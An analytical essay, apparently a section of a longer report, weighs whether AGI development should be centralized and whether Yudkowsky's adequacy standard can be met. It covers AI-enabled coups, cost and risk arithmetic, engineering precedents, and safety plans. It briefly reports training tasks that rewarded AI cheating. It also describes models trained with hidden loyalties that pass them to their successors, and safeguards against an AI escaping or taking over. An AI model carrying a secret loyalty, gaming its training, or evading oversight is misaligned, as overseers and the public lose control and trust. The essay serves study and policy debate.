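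Closure does little to stop rivals from discovering the same thing themselves. GCHQ's experience shows this, as do the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately in 2026. Once a lab releases a model, its rivals know that such a model is possible, and they can hire people who helped build it. California, where many leading labs are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

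Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to repeat the work. The Soviets obtained a description of a bomb and still had to build one, but a thief who copies the weights has the finished system and needs only the computers to run it. A lab that is seven months ahead at the start of a dangerous year would be five months short even with perfect secrecy, and it would have no lead if a spy copied its weights on the first day.

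## Is one central project more dangerous than several imperfect ones?

A country that wants to protect its lead could put all its AGI work into one project with a single security system. Critics of centralization argue that this would reduce the danger of a leak but introduce the danger of a monopoly.

Yudkowsky's standard does not require a single project. MIRI's 2017 summary, which Bensinger quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's document, allowed for builders ranging from a small startup to a multinational collaboration. Yudkowsky described a global Manhattan Project, but he labeled it unrealistic. It would have vastly more computing power and researchers than anyone else, something would keep rivals from racing it, and it could spend ten or more extra years on alignment. It would also somehow not answer to Trump, Putin or the Secretary-General of the United Nations.

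He advised readers not to try to create such a project. They could not give it trustworthy command or an alignment mindset, so they would only add a more formidable competitor building an unaligned AGI. If the project did align its AGI, the people likely to command it might use it to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

Yudkowsky shared the critics' fear of a government monopoly. But he expected any adequate project that succeeded to end up with a veto over everyone else's AGI, even if it started small. His advice against a global Manhattan Project therefore doesn't address the objection of critics who oppose the veto itself.

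### What would change with a single project?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson and published by the research organization Forethought, compares one project with several in detail. It uses "centralizing" to mean either merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader. The difference matters for Yudkowsky's standard, under which a merger of every lab would get the lowest grade that any of them had on each dimension.

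Hadshar and Davidson expected a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without a merger. A single project would also lose the benefits of competition, such as rivals examining each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible.

Centralizing could ease the race with China or make it worse. If the US pooled its computing power, it might gain a long enough lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might centralize too, or try to slow the US down by blockading Taiwan. The project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead. This last point is the most worrying for Yudkowsky's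 standard, because a long lead helps only if the project uses it to work on safety.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether centralizing speeds up research. One argued that progress in nuclear fusion slowed drastically once a single approach received most of the public funding. Another replied that the lack of better magnets and materials had held fusion back. If centralizing slows research down, people who want more time for alignment should count the slowdown in its favor.

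A single project has fewer systems to secure and better access to government protection. It is also a more valuable target, so it might face stronger and earlier attacks. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson thought centralizing was more likely to stop minor thieves from stealing a model than to stop China.

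A rough calculation shows how centralizing could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose that spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing from any one of five projects, independently of the others. The chance that they steal from at least one is about 41%, so a single project is safer unless its greater value makes a theft more than four times as likely. But the government could instead help all five improve their security. If it cut the risk at each to 2%, the combined risk would fall to just under 10%, about the same as for one project without that help.

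Hadshar and Davidson expected a single project to concentrate power, though they were unsure by how much. It would face no competitor with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, which is led by a single president. Designers could add checks, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. However, a monopoly could later go back on a promise to share, because it would have no rival to lose customers to.

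Hadshar and Davidson concluded that centralizing AI development was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they stressed their uncertainty. They thought they might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to restrain several companies, or if China did not speed up in response. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. One reader objected that their whole argument depends on this low figure, because who controls the AI matters only if people do control it.

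They also rejected the claim that centralization is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, a second company can split the market and still make money. A government that wants control for national security reasons can get much of it through defense contracts.

### How could a small group seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the worst outcome. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways.

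A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. These systems would refuse an illegal order only if someone had built them to, and the ruler might decide how to build them.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A lab's chief executive, or a spy on its staff, could train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them. Years later, an army might install one of those successors in its weapons without knowing whose orders the weapons would follow.

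A few people might have exclusive access to the best AI. Once AI can do most AI research, the leaders of one project could have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else can match or even knows about.

Having several projects does little to stop a president from ordering every supplier to build obedient systems, though an army that buys from several companies doesn't depend on one of them. It helps more against exclusive access, provided that the other labs are close behind and sell what they build. That protection fails if AI research speeds up so much that a three-month lead becomes decisive. Hadshar and Davidson suggested requiring the leading lab to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

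With several projects, more experts could notice if a model had a hidden loyalty. If four rivals searched independently and each had a 30% chance of finding the loyalty, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one would find it. But this assumes the rivals can test the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in their 2025 exchange.

More projects also mean more people in a position to attempt a coup. If each project's leader has a 1% chance of attempting one, the chance of at least one attempt is 1% with one project and about 5% with five. Five projects are therefore safer only if the other projects cut an attempt's chance of success to less than about a fifth of what it would be with one project. This seems plausible while the labs are evenly matched, but much less so once one is far ahead.

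Davidson and his co-authors recommended measures that would help with any number of projects. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, outside experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions would get access to the most powerful systems. These measures closely resemble Yudkowsky's demands for trustworthy command and common good commitment, except that people outside the project could check them.

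### Who gave them the right?

Even a project that never abused its power would face an objection about legitimacy, because a few hundred employees would be making a decision for eight billion people who had not chosen and could not dismiss them.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) accepted much of this. He wrote that in an ideal world, a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI. He argued that because no such collaboration exists, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. Like Yudkowsky, he did not think a single global project was attainable, though he supported more modest efforts at coordination.

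Soares agreed that a small group must not decide what the future looks like. He compared such a decision to the Romans permanently fixing their morals two thousand years ago. He thought the group should remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He was fairly optimistic that it would, because he thought people competent enough to align an AGI would also tend to see why they should give up the power it gave them. He also said that every serious alignment researcher he knew of was trying to avoid imposing their own values.

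But alignment researchers may not be in charge. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide how to use it. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition urging President Truman not to use it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him. Soares's reply is also about what the group should do with its power, while part of the objection is that nobody else could make the group do it. A promise to hand over power later is reliable only if the people who make it are trustworthy, which is why Yudkowsky put trustworthy command on his list.

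One commenter disputed Soares's starting point, arguing that governments might still make the decision instead of the labs. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and states signed the convention in 1972. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons took about two years. Another commenter had warned that most hopes for governance seem to depend on about fifty years of experience with human-level AI, but the world might have between one and five.

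The precedents show that governments can agree within four years if they start early enough. But the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons for about two decades after it signed the treaty banning them. If governments begin negotiating only when a lab announces an AGI, Soares is probably right that the people nearby will have to act first.

### Would rivals let a national project finish?

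In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other countries would not wait for such a program to succeed.

They reasoned that a rival state loses whether the project succeeds or fails. If the United States controls a superintelligence, it can dictate terms to everyone, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. A rival would therefore sabotage the project before either could happen. It could start with covert operations that spoil training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centers. The three called this condition "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured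 destruction, and thought it could keep the peace if countries managed it carefully, for example by placing data centers far from cities and letting each other see what goes on inside.

Hendrycks (2025), in *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, raised further practical difficulties. Satellites could easily find the project's data centers. Many researchers at American labs have family in rival countries, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Strict security would also slow the project down, reducing the lead it was meant to protect.

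Readers doubted that sabotage is as reliable a threat as nuclear retaliation. One pointed out that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for longer than days or weeks, and that AI companies have dozens of large data center sites. Another expected a determined state to put its computers underground and cut them off from outside networks. A rival would also have to know when to strike, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a project is a year or a week from superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja responded to such criticism and continued to defend deterrence.

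This objection applies more to openly seeking dominance than to centralizing. China would have much the same reason to fear a private American lab that was about to build a superintelligence. But a government project is a more obvious target, because its purpose is public and most of its computers may be in a few places.

### Designs and proposals

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tries to address the worries about both dictatorship and sabotage. It bases the project on Intelsat, the organization that countries founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. The AGI project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and forbid other frontier AI training on their territory.

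The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or which values it should have, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and could use a kill switch to shut down the data centers. China could join, and countries that did not join would still receive a share of the profits if they refrained from attacks and from their own large training runs, so they would have less reason to steal or sabotage.

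The draft treaty attached to the proposal requires two thirds of the votes for a major decision but leaves out the requirement that the founders separately agree. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If they bought all 23% on offer, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough to make every major decision alone.

The ban on outside training may also come too late. It would apply only above 10²⁷ operations, although the project could change that threshold. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of that, so a company could build a competing model without breaking the rule.

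The proposal's author warned that many of the specifics were surely wrong and has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because commercial incentives now seem to him more likely to solve alignment. He still thought governments should have a good design ready in case a crisis suddenly made them want one.

Hadshar and Davidson suggested two more limited kinds of centralization, included here for comparison:

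| Design | Who builds the AI | Who could stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Manhattan Project | One government program | The US government | Rivals may attack it, and a president could misuse it |
| Project modeled on Intelsat | Companies hired by several governments | The members by vote, or a founder with a kill switch | Countries must agree on a treaty before AGI arrives |
| Central training and testing only | One project makes the basic model, and companies adapt and sell it | Whoever oversees the project | Its staff have the newest model before anyone else |
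| Central approval | Existing companies | A body that must approve much more capable models | Companies may train in secret or win over the body |

Part of the public argument in 2026 was about who should own the existing companies. In June, Adam Thierer opposed central management and government ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). In November, Ackerman (2026) called on the American left to seize the companies in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, because he considered AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. From the right, Kyrylenko (2026) objected in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that even partial government ownership would concentrate more power in Washington.

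Ownership and centralization are different. A government that bought shares in five labs would still have five projects, each with its own staff and methods. But they would share an owner, who could discourage them from exposing each other's faults. A government can also gain control without owning a lab, as the US administration reportedly did in 2026 when it blocked several unreleased models.

The Manhattan Project may be a poor guide to a central AI project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the Army did not have to take the bomb away from anyone, while a central AI project would have to absorb or close companies with billions of dollars in revenue and more than a billion users.

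### The case for centralizing

Critics of centralization have to weigh these dangers against its advantages. With only one project, a decision to pause takes effect everywhere at once, and nobody has to trust a competitor's word or ask for an exemption from competition law. Qualified inspectors are also scarce, as the investigation at OpenAI showed, and a single project would let them concentrate on one set of models, training records and alarms.

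These advantages depend on independent inspectors, which a government may not want for a project it runs itself. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, and its regulator was too weak to challenge the designers. If a government believes its national security depends on being first, its inspectors may find it even harder to order a halt.

How much safety centralizing buys also depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose that any project that fails kills everyone, that projects fail independently, and that centralizing does not change the risk at each one:

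| Risk of failure at each project | Chance of survival with five projects | Chance of survival with one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 98% |
| 33% | 13% | 67% |
| 90% | Almost 0% | 10% |

Centralizing helps most in the middle row. In the top row it adds about eight percentage points, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship by more than that. People about as optimistic as Hadshar and Davidson can therefore reasonably prefer several projects.

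In the bottom row, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, reducing the number of projects still leaves a 90% chance of catastrophe. Someone with that view must care mainly about whether the remaining project is adequate. If a government merged today's labs under commanders who did not understand the danger, it would have fewer projects to watch but would have done nothing to make the remaining one safe.

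## Is the standard impossible to meet, and would that make it wrong?

Nine years after Yudkowsky wrote his document, no AI project has met all six of its demands. Critics argue that a standard nobody meets can't guide anyone. They add that nobody can test it, because its defenders can count every failure as confirmation and every success as luck. They also worry that it discourages modest improvements that would help.

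Yudkowsky never called the task impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's document, Bensinger recalled that MIRI also saw "various ways" for a project to become adequate in 2017. MIRI did not list them there, so organizations that have met similarly strict demands are better evidence that the standard can be met.

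### Submarines and the Space Shuttle

On 10 April 1963 the US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints that had to withstand sea pressure. During its last overhaul the shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, as many as it could without delaying the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 of the 3,000 were substandard.

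The Navy responded with a program called SUBSAFE, which covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface if it floods. For each part, the Navy demands "objective quality evidence", such as a measurement or a test of the metal, not just an inspector's opinion. A manager responsible for cost and schedule can't waive a requirement alone, because the engineers in charge of the requirements have to agree and a separate safety office checks the evidence.

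Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have full certification under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 21. Submarines improved in other ways too, but the difference is very large. Still, the program did not prevent a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma from falsifying test results for more than 240 batches of steel for Navy submarines from 1985 to 2017.

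The group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software was similarly strict. The journalist Charles Fishman described its work in Fast Company in 1996. About 260 people spent $35 million a year on a program of 420,000 lines, and its last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. He wrote that comparable commercial software would have 5,000. The group wrote 2,500 pages of specifications before changing about 6,400 lines to let the shuttle navigate by satellite. Separate teams wrote and tested the code. When the group found an error, it also asked what had allowed it and looked for others like it.

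Even so, an error stopped the countdown for the shuttle's first flight in April 1981. The backup computer could not synchronize with the main ones, a failure that occurred about once in 67 start-ups. NASA would have had a 47% chance of missing it in fifty trial start-ups. NASA fixed the problem and launched two days later, but a lab that hit a comparable error on Yudkowsky's "first critical try" would not be able to fix it and try again.

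The software group was also only one part of NASA, which lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 for reasons unrelated to software. In both cases, engineers had raised concerns and managers went ahead. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that a high score on one dimension does not make up for a low score on another.

The Navy and the software group had several advantages over an AI lab. They knew what success meant, and they could test most parts separately. Programmers wrote every line of the shuttle's software, while much of a model's behavior comes from training without anyone writing it down first. No competitor could make their caution pointless by launching first. The Navy developed its program by learning from a disaster that left most of the fleet intact.

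### What high-reliability engineering can teach

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work as a physicist at an engineering company. His colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and instruments for a probe that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as report a measurement at fixed intervals within a set margin of error.

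Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for an AGI. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company the way Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. People would want the AGI because it could work these things out for itself.

But Byrnes still thinks labs need the engineers' methods. His colleagues could test their instruments against heat and radiation, but the first flight into the Sun's atmosphere had to succeed. He thinks the first AGIs with a chance to seize power permanently must also go right the first time. He considers that task very difficult even with deep understanding and careful testing, and hopeless without them. He guesses that a specification for an AGI would describe its motives instead of its actions, but admits that he doesn't know how to write one.

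A reader replied that engineers could still make narrower things very reliable, such as a model's resistance to certain attacks. Byrnes compared this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track. He thought this was better than nothing, but said the car might still fail at high speed in cold rain.

So people can keep to a demanding standard for decades if they know what to check, however the dispute over high-reliability organizations is resolved. For a lab's security and chain of command, which resemble ordinary engineering and management, the main obstacles are money and time. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a security expert estimates that the secure version of a new kind of system takes two years longer to build than a careless one, or 50% longer, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound.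 A lab that could carelessly build an AGI in two years would therefore need at least three. Its competitors might be only months behind, so it could take the extra year without losing its lead only if somebody made them wait.

### What could an outsider check?

If only Yudkowsky could say whether a lab was adequate, the critics would be right that nobody can test the standard. But outsiders could check parts of all six dimensions:

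| Dimension | What an outsider could check | What would still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Who can order a release, and who can refuse | How the directors would behave in a crisis |
| Research closure | Who can open which files, and whether planted documents turn up elsewhere | Whether staff talk in private |
| Operational security | Whether a hired team can steal the code | Whether a major government could |
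| Common good commitment | The charter, and the owners' legal rights | Whether the leaders mean what they say |
| Alignment mindset | Written assumptions, and forecasts of how models will fail | Whether the staff's ideas would work for an AGI |
| Resources | Computing power, staff and money | How far ahead of secret rivals the lab is |

Alignment mindset is the hardest to check. Yudkowsky had no instructions for it that did not depend on particular people, and in 2017 judging it meant trusting him or Soares. The dialogue's explanation comes from the investor Paul Graham, who argued that people with good taste in design can recognize it in others, but that most chief executives lack it. So Samsung can't hire another Steve Jobs, and would end up with someone who is good at pretending to be him. MIRI thought people who lack a security mindset have the same trouble finding someone who has it.

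This may well be true, but it gives everyone else no way to tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares have the skill, and their research program largely failed. One reader also doubted that people either have a security mindset or lack it. Exam scores in a security class the reader knew about had one peak instead of two, which suggests that people have the skill to different degrees.

Forecasts would be a fairer test. Before a lab trains a model, its staff could write down how they expect it to misbehave, and an outsider could later compare the list with what happened. If an ordinary engineer foresees a quarter of the failures, someone no better would have only about a 0.1% chance of foreseeing 12 or more out of 20. The outsider would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise the staff could score well by listing everything that might go wrong. Someone who forecasts today's models well might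 still be wrong about an AGI, but others could at least check how good their forecasts of today's models had been.

A lab's general record is less useful. *Our work is low skill expression* points out that a strong poker professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered, and that luck far outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands. Labs release far too few models for anyone to separate skill from luck in their records. *Playing in the dark* adds that American planners in Vietnam saw their casualty statistics and kill ratios improve while they lost the war. Labs could make the same mistake if they rely on rising test scores. But a defender of the standard who dismisses a lab's successes as luck can't then treat its failures as proof that it falls short.

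### What would count against the standard?

The standard implies some predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If a lab that had just built an AGI managed to align it within weeks, there would be no dangerous year, and the lead times would be far too long. If several generations of models failed only in ways their predecessors had already shown in milder form, and the old fixes kept working, a lab would need much less foresight. If careless labs foresaw their models' failures as well as careful ones did, alignment mindset would matter little. And if thieves ran a stolen AGI for months and did only ordinary damage, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about leaks, though this would be too dangerous to test deliberately.

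Some of these observations could come before anyone builds an AGI. For example, if AI came to match the best human researchers in every field through small steps, the sudden jump that *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* predicts would be much harder to believe in.

So far the evidence is weak in both directions. AI has become far more capable since 2017 without a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky expected one only from systems able to overpower humanity. OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident, as one would expect of a lab with a poor alignment mindset, but the damage was too limited to show that such mistakes will be fatal.

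### The logistic success curve

MIRI's dialogue also explains why Yudkowsky was unimpressed by modest improvements. In it, an investor asks the security expert to help a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company's head isn't worried about anyone tricking the drones into giving money away. The expert puts the odds against a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might make success five times as likely, bringing the odds to 200,000 to 1, but both chances round to 0.0%.

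The dialogue calls this relationship a logistic curve. It is shaped like a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the curve shows how *p* changes as the logarithm of the odds rises. An improvement that multiplies the odds by five moves a project the same distance along the curve wherever it starts, but the effect on the probability varies enormously:

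| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds rise fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

Even in the top row, a gain of 0.0004 percentage points would save 32,000 lives on average if eight billion depend on the outcome. A gain that small is therefore not a good reason to do nothing, but it is a reason to do something else if a better project is available, which is what the expert recommends to the investor.

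Small improvements can also add up. Starting from odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against, five separate fivefold improvements in the odds raise the chance of success to only 0.3%, but nine raise it to 66%. The last four have such a large effect only because the first five came before them, so people who see no benefit from the early improvements might give up too soon.

Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion in April 2022. He expected humanity to fail, but proposed that people work to raise the log odds of its survival, which he called dying with more dignity. Christiano rejected most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked log odds as a unit. He imagined a great success in alignment research that lowered his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. They would seem to disagree about its value, but by both estimates it would roughly double the odds of survival.

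The slogan put many people off. Some readers thought it would demoralize potential helpers, though one said it had persuaded him to start working on alignment. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* offered an expression from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win. It recommended looking for strategies that might work, without betting everything on one unlikely scheme.

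So the curve makes partial work look useless only to someone who thinks we are near the bottom, and nobody has measured where we are on it.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, thinks we are nearer the middle. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries.

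In his story, aligning AI of roughly human ability is easy. The models learn human concepts from huge amounts of text, and a little further training makes them do what their supervisors intend. Labs add simple protections, such as training some AI systems to find faults in others. Aligned systems then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems might find a way to align their successors that takes few resources, persuade governments to act by demonstrating the danger, or fix security holes faster than attackers can find them.

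Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might improve too quickly for people to use the human-level systems, even those systems might develop dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 22%, which fits his estimate. But people who find one of these objections convincing probably find the others convincing too, so they will be far from the middle of the curve.

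He compared society's defenses to a bed net with large holes, which may still prevent malaria. He also thought that most successful human projects look like disasters up close.

One of Karnofsky's reasons has weakened. In 2023 labs used little reinforcement learning and seldom trained models on the outcomes of long tasks. He considered this fortunate, because such training can reward deception, but he guessed that the situation would change. It did, and by 2026 some training tasks rewarded cheating.

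In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky recommended work on alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. These overlap heavily with Yudkowsky's demands, but Karnofsky expected progress on any one of them to help, even if a lab did badly on the rest.

### Ten people at a careless lab

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research used as a benchmark a developer that wants less than a 1% chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AI tries hard to get around the safeguards. He expected competition to prevent labs from being this careful, so in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) he imagined one that falls far short, a hurried company where only ten employees take the danger of misalignment seriously. He developed many of his ideas with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt.

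These ten could collect evidence of danger, add safeguards, and work on a model that people could reasonably trust. They would have little influence, so their safeguards would have to be cheap and create almost no work for anyone else. Outside researchers could help by developing methods that the ten could use on a small budget. If a careless lab were clearly ahead, more careful labs might do more good by designing safeguards for it than by perfecting their own.

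Shlegeris supposed that the ten might get 3% of the company's computing power. Some commenters found this far too generous. One noted that ten people would be 1% of a thousand researchers, and guessed that they would get about 0.3% of the computing power. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, 3% is $300 million and 0.3% is $30 million. The same commenter doubted that the ten could add any useful safeguard without creating work for others, but conceded that they could probably monitor the company's own use of its models after the fact. Others warned that the company might keep its teams apart or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment.

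Events at OpenAI in 2026 partly support both sides. Ten employees could not have imposed the costly monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. But they might have got the company to turn on its existing monitors for the cybersecurity tests in July, and their colleagues would have had little reason to object.

This is a good answer to the claim that only adequate labs are worth helping. Shlegeris claimed only that ten such people at a lab could substantially reduce the risk, and the argument doesn't show that the lab would be safe.

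### What should a lab do if it can't comply?

A requirement can be real even if nobody can meet it. Before antiseptics, surgeons could not reliably prevent wound infections. Patients still needed clean wounds, and most surgeons sensibly avoided opening the abdomen. Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. That principle would excuse a lab for not being adequate, but it would not give the lab a reason to build an AGI anyway.

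A lab that accepts the standard but can't meet it could stop, as MIRI now wants every lab to do. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible lab that leads by 1 to 12 months. One option in the plan is for the lab to let rivals overtake it, put all its resources into safety research, and offer the results to whoever is ahead. The plan's creators doubted that a chief executive would agree to this, and thought competitors might not use the results. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, which follows an imaginary lab called Magma, also lists self-destruction among the outcomes the lab might aim for.

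Alternatively, the lab could go ahead as carefully as it can. Under the roadmap's default plan, the lab would pause once its AI is capable enough to take over safety research, and spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. Even so, by the roadmap's own account, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome".

Whether going ahead makes sense depends on what the lab's rivals would do. Suppose a careful lab has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and its careless rival has a 50% chance. If the careful lab's success would make the rival stop, going ahead is safer than stopping as long as the rival is more than 60% likely to go ahead if the careful lab stops. But if the rival builds its own system whatever happens, and the labs fail independently, the careful lab raises the risk from 50% to 65% by going ahead.

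The lab could also look for substitutes for what it lacks. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's 2025 safety plan because it depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any one of them does. Yudkowsky's standard has the same weakness. If a project has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the six demands, its chance of meeting all six is 1.6%. If each demand also has a backup that works half the time when the lab falls short, the chance rises to about 18%, which is still low but eleven times higher.

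Backups help only if they still work when the lab fails. In 2025 Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described auditing a model repeatedly during training, returning to an earlier stage whenever an audit found misalignment, and trying again. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, the developers would change their plans. This could make up for some lack of foresight, but a lab that audits itself may overlook the same problems it overlooked in training.

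An agreement between governments would be more independent. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States proposes joint AI regulation to China, and China accepts. The paper tries hard to make China's consent believable, but it simply assumes a wise American president.
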